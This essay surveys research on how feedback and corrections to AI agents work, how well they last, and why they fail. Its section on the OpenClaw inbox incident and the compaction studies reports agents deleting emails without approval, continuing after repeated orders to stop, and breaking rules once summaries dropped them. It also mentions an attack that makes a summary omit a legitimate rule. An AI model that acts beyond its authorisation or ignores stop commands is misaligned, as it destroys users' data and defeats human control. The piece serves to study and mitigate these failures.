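Researchers could recruit people who already use agents and, with their consent, add a few errors to the agents' work over several weeks. The errors might include a dangerous command in a permission prompt and a defect that makes a test fail. They should also include defects that no test catches, and choices like dropping incomplete rows, which break nothing but change the result. The researchers would reveal and reverse each error before it could do damage.

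Researchers should randomize when each error appears, so that a comparison between early and late prompts isn't also a comparison between people who click slowly and people who click quickly. They should also randomize whether the person sees a permission prompt, a plan or a list of decisions, and run an automated check in every case. They would have to count both the errors people caught and the sound work they rejected.

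Forty people with ten planted errors each would provide 400 errors, or 100 of each kind. With 100 errors, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and somewhat more because each person's judgments tend to be similar. That is enough to distinguish a 14% detection rate from a 60% one, but comparing the three ways of showing the work for each kind of error would take several times as many errors. The errors would also have to be rare, perhaps one in several hundred actions, or people would start looking for them. Even then, the results would probably overstate how many errors people catch, since participants would know that some were coming.

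The planted choices would be the hardest to score. Dropping incomplete rows, for example, is an error only if the researcher wanted to include everyone who gave an income, so before the agent began, the experimenters would have to ask her what the figure was for.

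## Whether specific feedback helps more than another attempt

When the researcher notices that $42,000 looks too high, she can tell the agent to try again, which takes a few seconds. Or she can find out what the script did and explain the mistake, which may take half an hour. The explanation is worth her time only if it improves the result more than a retry would.

An agent's second answer can be better than its first even if feedback had no effect. Suppose an agent happens to treat missing answers correctly in 30% of runs, and 100 people each ask it for the mean of the same survey data. Seventy get a wrong mean, and all 70 write a careful correction. Even if the agent ignored every correction, about 21 of them would get the right figure on the second attempt, and each would reasonably believe that the correction was the reason. A second attempt also adds computing time, and being asked again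 hints that the first answer was wrong, both of which can improve the result. To measure what feedback adds, experimenters have to compare retries with feedback to retries without it.

### Pass@K, Seq@K and normalised gain

Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *K* independent attempts, each starting from the same request with no sight of the others. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it within *K* attempts is

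1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 0.3 and five attempts, that comes to 83%. Pass@K is the average of this chance over all the tasks.

Seq@K, the measure that *Seq@K* introduces, is the share of tasks that a model solves within *K* attempts when it can see its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The chance for one task is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

where each *p* is the chance that this attempt succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Useful feedback raises the later probabilities. Feedback that ties the model to its first idea lowers them, so Seq@K can come out below Pass@K. A Seq@K score also means little unless it comes with a description of the feedback.

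Normalised gain is the share of initially unsolved tasks that the model solves by its last attempt. If *A*₁ is accuracy on the first attempt and *A*ₖ is accuracy by attempt *K*, it equals

(*A*ₖ − *A*₁) / (1 − *A*₁)

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised gain to compare models that start from different levels. On programming contest problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% at the first attempt and about 81% by the tenth, with advice from other models between attempts. Gemma4-31B rose from 58% to 91%. Their normalised gains are about 0.41 and 0.79, so the model that looked weaker on the first attempt was the better one to correct. But normalised gain mixes the effect of advice with the effect of trying again, and separating them also requires a comparison without advice.

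### A puzzle with 1,024 answers

Telling an agent only whether its work is right gives it very little information when several things could be wrong. Suppose the survey task involves five choices: how to treat missing answers, implausible incomes, duplicate entries and survey weights, and which of several income questions to use. Each choice has four options, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. The researcher wants exactly one, and the agent has no idea which.

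A verdict on the whole result rules out only one combination, while a verdict on each choice rules out one option for every choice the agent got wrong. After three attempts, any choice that is still wrong has only one option left, so the fourth attempt must succeed.

| Chance of having solved it by | Verdict on the whole result | Verdict on each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Attempt 2 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
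| Attempt 3 | 0.3% | 23.7% |
| Attempt 4 | 0.4% | 100% |

Random guessing without feedback would also reach 0.4% by the fourth attempt, because the guesses would rarely repeat one of the 1,024 combinations. If the researcher named the right option for each choice, the agent would finish on its second attempt.

Real tasks are usually easier than this. A capable model doesn't treat all options as equally likely, and when told that an answer is wrong, it can recheck its script. A verdict should therefore help more when the model can find the fault by checking its own work.

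### Thirteen models advising one another

Cupiał and colleagues tested thirteen open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, on four kinds of problem whose answers a program can check. A student model attempted a problem. If it failed, a teacher model read the attempt and wrote advice without revealing the answer. The student then tried again, up to ten attempts in all. In the main runs the teachers didn't know the answer either, though on the programming and grid puzzles they saw an automatic report of what had failed. Every model took both roles, which made 169 pairs for each kind of problem.

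Each student also worked without advice and was told to revise its previous solution. Unlike in Pass@K, the student saw its last attempt and could infer that it was wrong. The table shows the share of problems solved by the tenth attempt.

| Problems | Unguided retry | Model's own feedback | Best outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
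| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On the mathematics problems, students started at about 23%. They gained 37 points with the best outside advice, but they gained 21 points by retrying without advice. On the other three kinds of problem, retrying without advice produced between 43% and 51% of the gain that came with the best advice. Comparing only the scores before and after the advice would therefore make its effect look about twice as large as it was.

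The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of outside advice, because it reports only the teacher that turned out best for each student. With 512 mathematics problems, picking the highest score among thirteen equally good teachers could add three or four points by chance. A user also can't try thirteen advisers and keep the best one. Averaged over all the teachers, students solved 52% of the mathematics problems, about eight points more than with an unguided retry.

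The choice of student explained at least three quarters of the variation in how much a pair gained, while the choice of teacher explained at most 13%. Advice can work only if the student understands it and applies it without losing what was already right. But these percentages depend on which models took part. The students ranged from one that solved almost no contest problems to one that solved two thirds of them on the first attempt, and with a narrower range, the teachers would have explained more of the variation. A user who has already chosen an agent can only change the advice. For a given student, the gap between the best and worst teacher averaged 16 points in mathematics and programming, 12 on the language puzzles and 9 on the grid puzzles.

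In roughly a third of the comparisons, the teacher model that was worse at solving the problems gave better advice. Advising also requires working out where the student went wrong and explaining it in terms the student can use.

Strong student models gained little from advice on mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B solved 67.8% of problems by retrying and 69.7% with advice from its best teacher, while the weaker Llama-8B went from 24.6% to 51.8%. Today's leading agents are much stronger than any of these models, so general advice on a mathematics problem would probably help them little. The survey researcher can instead offer her knowledge of what the figure is for.

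In a follow-up test with four Gemma models, the share of language puzzles that students solved by the tenth attempt rose from 19.5% to 46.3% when the teachers were given the answers. Knowing the answer made much less difference in mathematics. A separate model judged that no more than 5% of the teachers' messages gave away the solution.

### What the adviser has to know

*Seq@K* contains the clearest comparison of informed and uninformed feedback. It uses the DKR benchmark, in which a model must satisfy a list of detailed requirements. In one task, the model reviews a podcast for ethics and content safety under 18 requirements. In another, it acts as a strength coach for women and must turn away a man, giving his gender as the reason. A model could reason about that request for a long time without discovering that it must state the reason.

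The researchers took the requirements that a model missed on its first attempt and counted how many it met in the best of its later attempts, up to five in all. They pooled the results from five models, each tested on 30 tasks.

| What the model received after a failed attempt | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict | 34.4% |
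| A critique from a model that didn't know the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that knew them | 73.8% |

Luck and selection can produce a repair rate of 36.5% without any feedback. In the puzzle with five choices, an agent that got all five wrong and then made four blind guesses would get an average of 2.3 right in its best guess, which would count as a repair rate of 45%.

The verdict helped no more than giving no feedback. The difference of 2.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −11.5 to 5.8, so a modest benefit or harm is possible, but not an effect close to that of an informed critique. Uninformed critiques didn't help more either, although they contained many comments and questions.

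The improvement came from knowing the requirements rather than from having a more capable critic. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 77% of its failed requirements when it critiqued its own work with the list of requirements in view. Opus and one other model also received a more directive style of critique when the list was used, which could account for part of their improvement. The other three models received the same style of critique with and without the list, and they still repaired about 70% to 75% of failed requirements with it, compared with 31% to 44% without it.

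The informed critics knew, in effect, how the work would be graded, which would be a flaw in a test of reasoning. But users normally have this knowledge, because they, not the agent, decide what counts as a good result.

In the same paper, a verdict worked well when a model could find the fault by itself. The next table gives the share of 40 programming tasks from the HumanEval Pro benchmark that four models solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

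| Model | Independent attempts | Verdict only | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

"Failed tests shown" means that the model saw the input, expected output and actual output of up to two tests that its code had failed. Sonnet gained 26 points from a verdict alone, probably because it could reread its code and work out why it had failed. Qwen gained nothing from a verdict and only 13 points from the failed tests.

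These four models scored within 11 points of each other with independent attempts, but their scores with detailed feedback ranged from 46% to 98%. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, none involving programming, a model's gain from independent retries was almost uncorrelated with its gain from feedback. A user who expects to correct an agent should therefore test it with feedback. The researchers simulated choosing among the four models on ten sample tasks. Choosing by five independent attempts led to a model that solved 71% of new tasks with feedback. Choosing by three attempts with feedback led to one that solved 97%, and the trial cost less.

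### Three levels of detail

Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how detailed the feedback was while keeping the fault the same. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and used another model to make four faulty versions of each, one for each kind of error, for a total of 2,000. Some errors reversed cause and effect or changed a name or a logical condition. Others left out something essential, such as the clause in a database command that limits a deletion to inactive accounts.

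A model then tried to improve each faulty answer, either without feedback or with simulated user feedback at one of three levels of detail.

| Feedback | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

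Every step helped both models, but the smaller one gained more. The larger one, Gemini 3 Flash, found most of the errors once it was given a reason to look, so even the full explanation added only nine points. These errors made an answer false or unsafe, so a knowledgeable reader could notice them without asking anyone. It is harder to notice that a survey has left out people it should include, because nothing in the answer is false.

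The team also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The larger model addressed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% after seeing it. The smaller model did so in 26% and 53% of cases. These figures are less certain, because a model did the scoring and its scores agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on this material. The team had removed complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A model has little chance of guessing such preferences, so feedback about them might have made a larger difference.

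Automated judges often failed to recognise a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real conversations in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which version was better. It chose the fixed version in 34% of cases for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Revisions made without feedback tended to change style and formatting more, which seems to have made the judge more likely to choose them. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to check whether an agent has followed a correction, at least if the second model sees only the two versions and isn't told what was wrong.

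### Feedback that the model doesn't use

Good feedback can still fail. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 and several Llama models under close to ideal conditions. A feedback model with access to the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, explained each mistake, and a filter hid the final answer from the models being tested. These models had up to ten attempts at nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions and long multiplication.

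Detailed feedback helped a great deal. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73% with it, compared with 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. But the models' scores levelled off below what they would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on the science questions.

Jiang and colleagues then had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, it classified between 63% and 100% of these failures as resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and correct but the model didn't incorporate it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they could have crossed off each rejected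 option.

"Resistance" may suggest more stubbornness than the evidence supports, since a model that accepts the advice but then makes an arithmetic error could also be counted as resistant. The team looked for causes but found no link between resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the length of its reasoning. Forcing a model to discard answers it had already given helped but didn't close the gap.

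Those models are now well over a year old, and *Seq@K* tested newer ones. On a benchmark of complicated instructions, seven of them solved between 93% and 100% of tasks within five attempts when shown which instructions they had missed. The tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the results don't directly measure progress, but they suggest that resistance is no longer a general barrier.

It hasn't disappeared, though. The same researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. Of these, 22% satisfied none of the outstanding requests, 34% satisfied at least one fully or partly but not all, and 44% satisfied all of them. A second Claude model gave the same classification for 80% of a sample, so these shares are approximate.

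On programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's new attempts were identical to the previous one. In one case, the failed test called a function by a name the model had never used. On its fourth attempt, the model noted the mismatch but attributed it to a copying error in the task and kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 changed the name on its second attempt and passed.

Other revisions changed the wrong thing. In one case, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs that had to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting pointless. The feedback said the model should have declined, but in each new attempt it still answered the question and only recommended a different kind of painting work.

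### Repairs that break something else

A revision can also do everything the feedback asks and still fail, because it breaks something that was right before. In the podcast review, GPT-5.2 missed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16 on its first attempt. Over the next four attempts it missed:

- 8, 11 and 16
- 4 and 16
- 4
- 11

Requirement 4 was to flag damaging generalisations about groups of people, and requirement 11 was to refer seriously unethical material to someone else and not rewrite it. The model finally met requirement 4 by proposing rewrites, which broke requirement 11. It failed only one requirement on two of its attempts, but it never passed.

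Such failures were common in tasks with many requirements and rarer in programming. Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they review everything again after asking an agent for one fix, and these failures are a good reason to do so. In the survey case, an agent told to put back the 240 people might correct the mean income but spoil the pension table by filling in their missing pension answers with estimates.

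In long exchanges, compaction, which replaces earlier attempts with a summary, can also make corrections less effective. When the *Seq@K* researchers tested this, success hardly changed on programming tasks or complicated instructions, but it fell by 6 points on DKR, 7 on research reports and 14 on health questions. A summary that keeps only the gist of an earlier answer may not show which sentences had satisfied the user. Cupiał and colleagues likewise found that Gemma models generally did better when they could see several earlier rounds rather than only the last.

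Most of the benefit from feedback comes early. In that study, the first attempt after feedback produced 31% to 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, and the first five produced 71% to 87%. Easy problems are solved first, leaving harder ones for later attempts, so the decline doesn't prove that a fourth correction is useless. It does suggest changing something else after two clear corrections have failed, such as starting a new session with the correction in the opening request.

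### Wrong and outdated feedback

Users sometimes give wrong feedback, which can be worse than none. Uninformed critiques reduced Opus 4.7's repair rate on DKR from 37% to 26%, though the comparison covered only 30 tasks. GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of the mathematics problems by simply retrying, but 62% when it followed its own advice. An adviser who knows the answer can still explain it badly. On one broad knowledge test, Jiang and colleagues' classifier attributed 28% to 31% of Claude 3.7's remaining errors to poor feedback.

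*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to a working session. Each of its 100 programming tasks has a simulated user whose circumstances add requirements. One user is a shop owner who can't install software, and another is an analyst without permission to create a database index. The user reveals these requirements in stages and complains when the agent hasn't met one. To pass, the agent must produce working code and meet every added requirement. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass rate of 48% at its highest reasoning setting.

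That score doesn't show how much the complaints helped. The team also looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve in their plain form but failed once the user was involved. The design is more useful for seeing how feedback can go wrong. In most sessions, an automatic evaluator judges a requirement mainly from the agent's replies, so an agent that made a change without mentioning it might be told that the change is missing. A person who reads only the agent's final message could make the same mistake.

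Wang and colleagues also fix all the requirements before a session begins, so the simulated user can't change her mind. Real users do change their minds, and their earlier corrections stay in the context alongside the new ones. If the researcher first asks for a mean over everyone who gave an income and later decides to leave out people under 18, the agent has to work out whether the second instruction replaces the first or narrows it, unless she says which. Feedback can also be out of date when it arrives if she writes it about one version of the script while the agent is already editing the next.

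A wrong diagnosis does the most damage when it is given as an order. Suppose the researcher wrongly suspects that the agent removed people with low incomes and tells it to stop filtering by income. The agent may then rewrite a step that worked. If she instead reports what she saw (640 people in the result, 1,000 in the file) and labels her explanation as a guess, the agent can check the cause before it acts.

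### What people write instead

Most users give much less information than the adviser models in these experiments. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or a complaint that the text didn't flow. The share is low partly because many conversations are single questions that received a satisfactory answer.

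To find out why people say so little, the team interviewed 16 users, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots and coding tools for complex work. After a bad answer, users most often repeated or rephrased the request. "Out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Others started a new conversation, tried a different model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. Some less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

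Starting a new conversation with the same request corresponds to an independent attempt in the experiments, while repeating the request gives the agent little more than a verdict. On DKR, neither helped more than luck would. Asking again is a reasonable first move when the model is capable and can find the fault itself, because it takes little effort.

Sharma and colleagues take four marks of good feedback from research on teaching. It refers to the goal, says what to change, is clear, and continues over several rounds. They also identify four barriers:

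- **Common ground.** The model drifts away from the goal, and the user gives up on bringing it back.
- **Verifiability.** Checking an answer takes work, so under time pressure people rely on a "gut check" and have nothing specific to object to.
- **Communication.** People can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the model seldom asks.
- **Informativeness.** The model does more or less than the user wanted, and the user replies with too little detail for it to recover.

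One interviewee stopped offering feedback once the model had got basic things wrong more than twice, which is about the right time to stop if the model keeps giving the same answer. The team then built a version of a chatbot with six aids aimed at these barriers. In a test, 20 people gave more frequent and higher-quality feedback with this version than with the ordinary interface. So at least part of the problem lies in the tools rather than in users' ability to explain themselves.

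### A correction for the survey file

The researcher could write her correction at any of the three levels that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested.

1. **Something is wrong.** "The mean income looks too high. Please check it."
2. **What is wrong.** "The mean covers only 640 people. You removed 240 who gave their income but skipped another question."
3. **What is wrong and how to fix it.** "The mean covers only 640 people, because you removed 240 who gave their income but skipped another question. It should describe everyone who gave an income. Remove a row only if the income itself is missing, and leave the other tables as they are. The new mean should cover 880 people. Report the count with the mean, and tell me if the count is different."

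The first message takes almost no effort to write, and a strong agent might well find the deleted rows. But the message also gives the agent a reason to lower the number by any plausible means, such as cutting off the highest incomes. The result could be close to $39,000 and still describe the wrong people.

The second would probably be enough for many current agents, since the repair is fairly obvious once somebody has named the fault. It leaves open whether the agent should estimate the skipped answers or ignore them. The third takes a minute longer to write, and each part of it has some evidence behind it:

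| Part of the message | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Who is missing from the mean | For the smaller model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, describing the fault raised the share of errors fixed from 60% to 66%. |
| Whom the mean should describe | The agent can't work this out from the file. In *Seq@K*, critics who knew the requirements doubled the repair rate. |
| Which rows to remove | Adding the fix raised the smaller model's share from 66% to 81%. |
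| What to leave alone | GPT-5.2 kept breaking one requirement of the podcast review while it repaired another. |
| The expected count of 880 | Failed tests with their expected outputs took Sonnet 4.6 from 62% to 98%. |
| A request to report the count | In 22% of revisions, the model did nothing that the feedback asked, and the count lets her check this at a glance. |
| A request to say if it differs | She may have miscounted, and an agent that simply aims for 880 would hide her mistake. |

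The order of the feedback matters a little too. The researchers who showed models their failed tests also told them to fix the general logic and not to write code for those particular cases. For the same reason, the researcher states her rule before the number it should produce.

Nobody has tested this message as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from models revising a single answer, often with feedback that another model wrote, and an agent in the middle of a long job has more to keep track of. The third message also assumes that she has already found the 240 people, which takes most of the half hour. She can shorten that search by asking the agent for row counts before and after each step, which is useful even when she has no idea what went wrong.

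## Whether a correction lasts beyond the moment

Suppose the researcher's correction worked, and the agent now reports $39,000 over 880 people. An hour later it moves on to household spending, and next month she will give it a new survey with its own gaps. Whether it handles those gaps her way depends on where the correction is stored by then.

A correction stays in the live context until the session ends. It can last longer if it is saved in a rules file, a set of standing instructions that the harness loads into every new session. It can also be saved in a searchable memory, a larger store from which software fetches the few entries that seem relevant to the current task. Training can also incorporate the correction into the model's weights.

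| Place | How a correction gets there | What makes it fail | Who can inspect or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live context | The user types it | Compaction drops it, or the session ends | The user, who can reread the conversation and take an instruction back in a new message |
| Rules file | The user or the agent writes it down | Someone overwrites it, another rule contradicts it, or the agent reads it and doesn't follow it | Anyone who can open the file |
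| Searchable memory | Software extracts it from the conversation | The software merges it with another entry, or the search doesn't return it | The user, if the product lists the entries, though she can't easily predict which ones a task will bring up |
| Weights | The developer trains the model on it, usually along with many other people's feedback | Later training weakens it, or a new model replaces the old one | Nobody can read it there, and only whoever controls the model can go back to earlier weights |

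Part of a correction can also survive in the work itself. Once the agent has rewritten the cleaning script to filter on income alone, the script keeps doing so even if the researcher's message disappears. But the script contains no instruction for the agent to leave the other tables alone or to warn her when the count is off.

### An instruction lost in an inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost an instruction this way in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars, to go through an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduced on his blog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction.

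The same workflow had worked well on a small test inbox, which was probably too small to trigger compaction. Yue later called moving from there to her whole inbox a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. The explanation is Yue's own. She told a commenter that she had previously removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have contributed.

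The agent then ignored her orders to stop, which compaction doesn't explain. Within about two minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached the computer and shut it down. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers who told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command for stopping it, the single word "stop". None of her three messages was that word alone. A built-in command is safer in an emergency because it doesn't rely on the model to interpret a sentence.

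Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved her instruction as a permanent rule. According to Tom's Hardware, it saved the rule in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction.

### How much compaction drops

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar case 100 times. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

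The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Repetition may not have helped more because a summary can also change the description of the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

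*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests whether the danger comes from compaction itself or only from the loss of instructions. Models worked with the full context, a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do, or a summary that omitted them. They never broke the limits in the first two conditions but broke them 87% of the time in the third. The paper calls the four domains in this test "high-yield", so 87% probably isn't a typical rate. The contrast still suggests that a summary can be safe if it keeps the limits.

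Estimates of how often summaries keep instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long histories, and the methods they tested retained 17% on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them as scored by one judge model, and about 75% as scored by a second.

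For everyday coding, the higher figure is probably the better guide. Wang and colleagues built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, an average of 128 in the chat material, and by default put the instruction in the first one. A model summarizing such a history could reasonably treat that instruction as no longer applicable. The study also used mostly smaller open-weight models. But joined conversations can't fully explain the low retention, because no method kept more than 29% of 126 instructions from real software issues.

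Both studies found that instructions about how to work are among the easiest to lose. In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researcher's correction contains all three kinds. A summary would probably keep the request for a mean over everyone who gave an income, but would be more likely to drop "tell me if the count is different" and "leave the other tables as they are".

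The losses add up in long runs. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, which prohibited copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule missing from one can't be recovered from it later. Rules were lost even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, but Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51, so newer models may lose fewer.

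A team that looked only at benchmark scores could miss this. When Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction started, the scores of the two models with the largest contexts hardly changed. Those agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but those files didn't contain the rules. Some agents broke the rules, but they started doing so before the first compaction, so losing text can't be why they started.

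Instructions can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this fading from deletion by compaction, and cites research in which prohibitions weakened as a conversation grew longer. It also describes an attack that makes a summary omit a legitimate rule. Compaction can set back a repair in progress too, as it did on some tasks in *Seq@K*.

### Keeping a rule out of the summary's reach

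Users can make an instruction a little more likely to last by changing how they word it. In one of the setups that Wang and colleagues tested, the summary kept 9% of plainly worded instructions, 22% of those preceded by "This is an important constraint", and 24% when the user also said that the instruction applied for the rest of the session. Repeating an instruction also helped, and giving it later in the conversation helped in most cases.

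A separate list worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the software attached to the summary after compaction. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. The team then asked a model questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the instruction. The model chose that answer 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54%, close to guessing, with the summary alone.

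A rules file works similarly and also lasts into the next session. The researcher could add one line: "When averaging a survey question, leave out only the people who didn't answer that question, and report how many remain." She can read, change or delete it at any time. Keeping track of such files takes some care; Yue wasn't sure she had found every instruction in hers. A deny rule is still safer for anything an agent must never do.

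### Having a rule and following it

A rule that remains in the context may still not change what the agent does. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this using one person's work with coding agents over about two months. From 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each, they collected 142 cases in which an agent had gone against one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of these into new test tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as removing temporary files before finishing. The rules and memories came from the other 123 cases.

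Six models then did the tasks without any mention of the preferences in the request. The table shows how often they followed them.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system for agents | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and checks | 70.1% |

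Without rules, the agents did what the user wanted almost a third of the time, perhaps because some of the preferences are ordinary good practice. Mem0, a searchable memory, raised this by 11 percentage points. Written rules did better, but the researchers had edited them by hand, while Mem0 worked from records of the original corrections, so the editing may explain part of the gap.

Giving the agents only the relevant rules didn't help. The result differed by one point from the result with the full list, or about two judgments out of 174, so having too many rules in the context was probably not the main problem. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

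The checks added about 16 points over the relevant rules alone. For example, a memory might record that the user likes agents to clean up debug files. A rule with a check also makes the software look for leftover files in the folder before the agent finishes. All these percentages are based on one user's preferences, so they are better for comparing the methods than for estimating how often agents in general obey.

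### From a correction to a tested check

TellOnce is also the name of the system that Zhou and colleagues built to produce such rules automatically. It works without changing the model's weights:

1. A model reads each user message and looks for a possible lasting correction. If it finds one, it consults the recent conversation to work out what the user means, but every rule has to rest on her own words.
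2. It decides whether the requirement should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" doesn't create a rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" does. If the scope is unclear, the system doesn't activate a rule.
3. It compares the correction with the existing rules, then revises one, replaces one or adds a new one. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.
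4. It chooses a way to check the rule. Ordinary code can enforce a word limit, but matters of meaning need a language model. A clear rule without a reliable check stays as guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
5. It tests the check on three to nine examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gets every example right.
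6. In later tasks, it shows the agent the rules that apply and checks proposed actions, finished files and the final reply. It can block an action or ask for a revision, up to three times per user message. The agent can appeal once per reply by presenting evidence.

The researcher's correction might not become a lasting rule as she wrote it, because it refers only to this mean. If she added "in all our surveys", the system could store it. A check could then compare the number of people included in a mean with the number who answered that question. It would need both counts, but in the original run the script never printed a row count, so the check would have returned "unknown", which doesn't stop the agent.

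Many rules can't have a check because what the software can observe isn't enough to judge them reliably. This was true of 19 of the 31 rules in a separate test. Eight of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed all its tests.

### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce on the ClawArena benchmark, where an agent works through a series of questions while its files change, and on the travel-planning part of another benchmark, MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with their own preferences, corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

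The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem is a rival memory system. The plain-text column shows results when the agent is given all of TellOnce's rules, with no selection or checking.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce rules as plain text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
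| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six rows, and the agents did about as well on the tasks as with the other methods. But plain text produced 84% to 93% of the reduction on MemoryArena. On ClawArena, it produced just over two thirds of the reduction for the two GPT models and about 40% for Haiku. A user who writes clear rules in a file could get much of the benefit without special software. The checks matter more when an agent reads a rule and then doesn't follow it, as Haiku often did.

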